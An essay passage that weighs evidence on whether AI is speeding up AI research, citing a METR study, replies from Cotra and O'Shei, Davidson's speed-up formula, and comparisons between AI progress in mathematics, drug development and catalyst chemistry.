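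Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI doubling the speed of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that the company has already crossed it, and adds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but took no part in the study.

O'Shei (2026) replies in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that faster engineers still have to wait for computers and electricity to test their ideas. He also notes that the public version of the study omits most of the evidence METR found most informative.

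He mentions informal reports from Anthropic's staff that AI tools had made researchers twelve times as productive. If that were right and computing power had stayed the same, Davidson's formula would predict progress 3.5 times as fast for θ = 0, 3.0 for −0.2, 2.6 for −0.4 and 1.8 for −1. All but the first of these speeds fall within METR's range. The study is therefore good evidence that AI research has sped up, but it can't settle the dispute, because the rival estimates differ too little at this stage.

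Later measurements should separate them better, but may be difficult to make. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### Other reasons for the difference

Recent progress in mathematics supports the view that physical tests limit other fields. Mathematicians don't have to wait for laboratory results, so better thinking could speed up their work directly. Within a few months, AI systems and people using them solved dozens of open problems, including one unsolved since 1859. Drug developers also had capable AI, but the drug rentosertib will still need ten or eleven years to reach patients.

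The comparison is imperfect, though, because mathematics also has an unusually clear definition of success. Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, while a new drug may help some patients and harm others, and doctors may disagree about whether it's worth taking. A proof is also finished once it passes. In his blog post *The Mathocalypse*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. He expects some uses to emerge once people understand the ideas, but that will take more work, and perhaps physical trials.

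Training data are also easier to get in these fields. An AI can practise on millions of problems and have every attempt checked by a program, whereas AlphaFold 2 learned from protein shapes that experimenters had taken decades to collect. This is partly because the tests are fast, since a field whose tests take a year each will have few results to learn from.

Physical tests can't fully explain the gap between mathematics and medicine. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded at 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another, though both kinds were done entirely on computers. Some of the gap would probably remain even if a drug trial took a day.

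A fairer comparison would keep the definition of success equally clear and vary only the length of the test. Catalysts would suit this well because their activity and lifetime can both be expressed as plain numbers. A chemist can measure a new catalyst's activity within hours, but has to run it for months to find out how long it lasts. If AI improved activity much faster than lifetime, the slow test would be the likely reason, although chemists would also have to check that lifetime isn't harder to improve for other reasons.
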